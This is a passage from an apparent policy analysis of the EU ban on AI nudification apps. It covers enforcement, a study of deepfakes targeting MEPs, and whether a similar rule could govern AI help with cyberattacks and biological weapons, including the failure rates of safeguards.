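The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Firms therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final. The draft complements the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, so courts might later reject even a clear definition of "significant technical modification" in the new ones.

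On the same day, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because a store or search engine that only helps people find an app is usually neither its provider nor its deployer. An app store can still remove an undressing app for most of its users, even if the seller is anonymous. The requests do not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

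Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament to see how widespread the problem was. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, but only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on *gateway* sites, which put a link to an undressing tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. Other results were old search records, some of which may never have led to an image. Still, the gateway pages show how easy it is to find a tool and a target together.

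A gateway site that only links to someone else's app probably does not place that app on the market, so Shultz and colleagues want the ban extended to such sites. They also want it to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and they recommend duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. These duties make sense because they find that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. Even a large fine would do little to deter a seller whom no European authority can identify, but losing its payment service might.

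National authorities are the main enforcers, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Soares reported in June that many of them lacked the necessary legal powers. The AI Office would normally handle a case about a chatbot like Grok, because the same corporate group supplies the model and the chatbot. If an unrelated advertising agency misused that chatbot, a national authority would handle the agency's case. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, it has up to four months to tell them whether it will. That is a long time for victims whose pictures are spreading, although they can also go to court.

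Michael McNamara, a member of parliament who helped lead the work on the law, says it stops the harm "at source". This could be true of hosted services that obey it, but not of software people already have on their own computers.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

A legislature could adapt this formula to cyberattacks or weapons. It could forbid suppliers from offering a system that is intended to help with such attacks, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly helps with them. Users would break the rule only if they sought that help for an attack.

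Parts of this would work well for cyberattacks. Security firms could keep using capable models, because the rule would not require A to remove the models' hacking ability. A company can also authorise a security firm to attack its network as a test, which is a close equivalent to consent, so A could ask for proof of that permission before its model helped. E, the private individual who wants to break into somebody else's network, would have no such permission. Biological weapons have no such equivalent, because nobody could validly consent to an engineered pandemic on everyone else's behalf.

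Proving a violation would be harder than it is with images. An inspector can see immediately that a picture is a realistic nude, but may need a simulated network to test whether a cyberattack plan works. With a biological weapon, a full test might be dangerous. The inspector would also have to show how much the AI's answer added to what the user could already do.

The greatest difficulty is setting the standard for safeguards. If safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous help, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. A failure that produces an intimate image is serious for the person depicted, but the provider can correct the fault before it harms many others. The correction may come too late if the output is the missing step in a plan for a pandemic.

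To keep the chance of any success below 1% over those 1,000 attempts, the safeguards could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 test attempts without a failure. Even then, real attacks would not be independent of each other, because one person who found a method could share it with the rest.

One failure would not always cause a disaster, since authorities may still stop the physical steps of a biological attack, and victims can recover from most cyberattacks. The formula therefore seems suitable for ordinary hacking, where a provider can learn from early misuse, but much less so for pandemics or attacks on a power grid.

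For those harms, a legislature would have to require testing before release, set a much higher standard than "sufficiently reduce", cover models as well as systems, and specify which alterations the safeguards must survive. If no safeguard met the standard, A could comply only by removing the ability or withholding the model from most users, and the rule would then be a capability limit.
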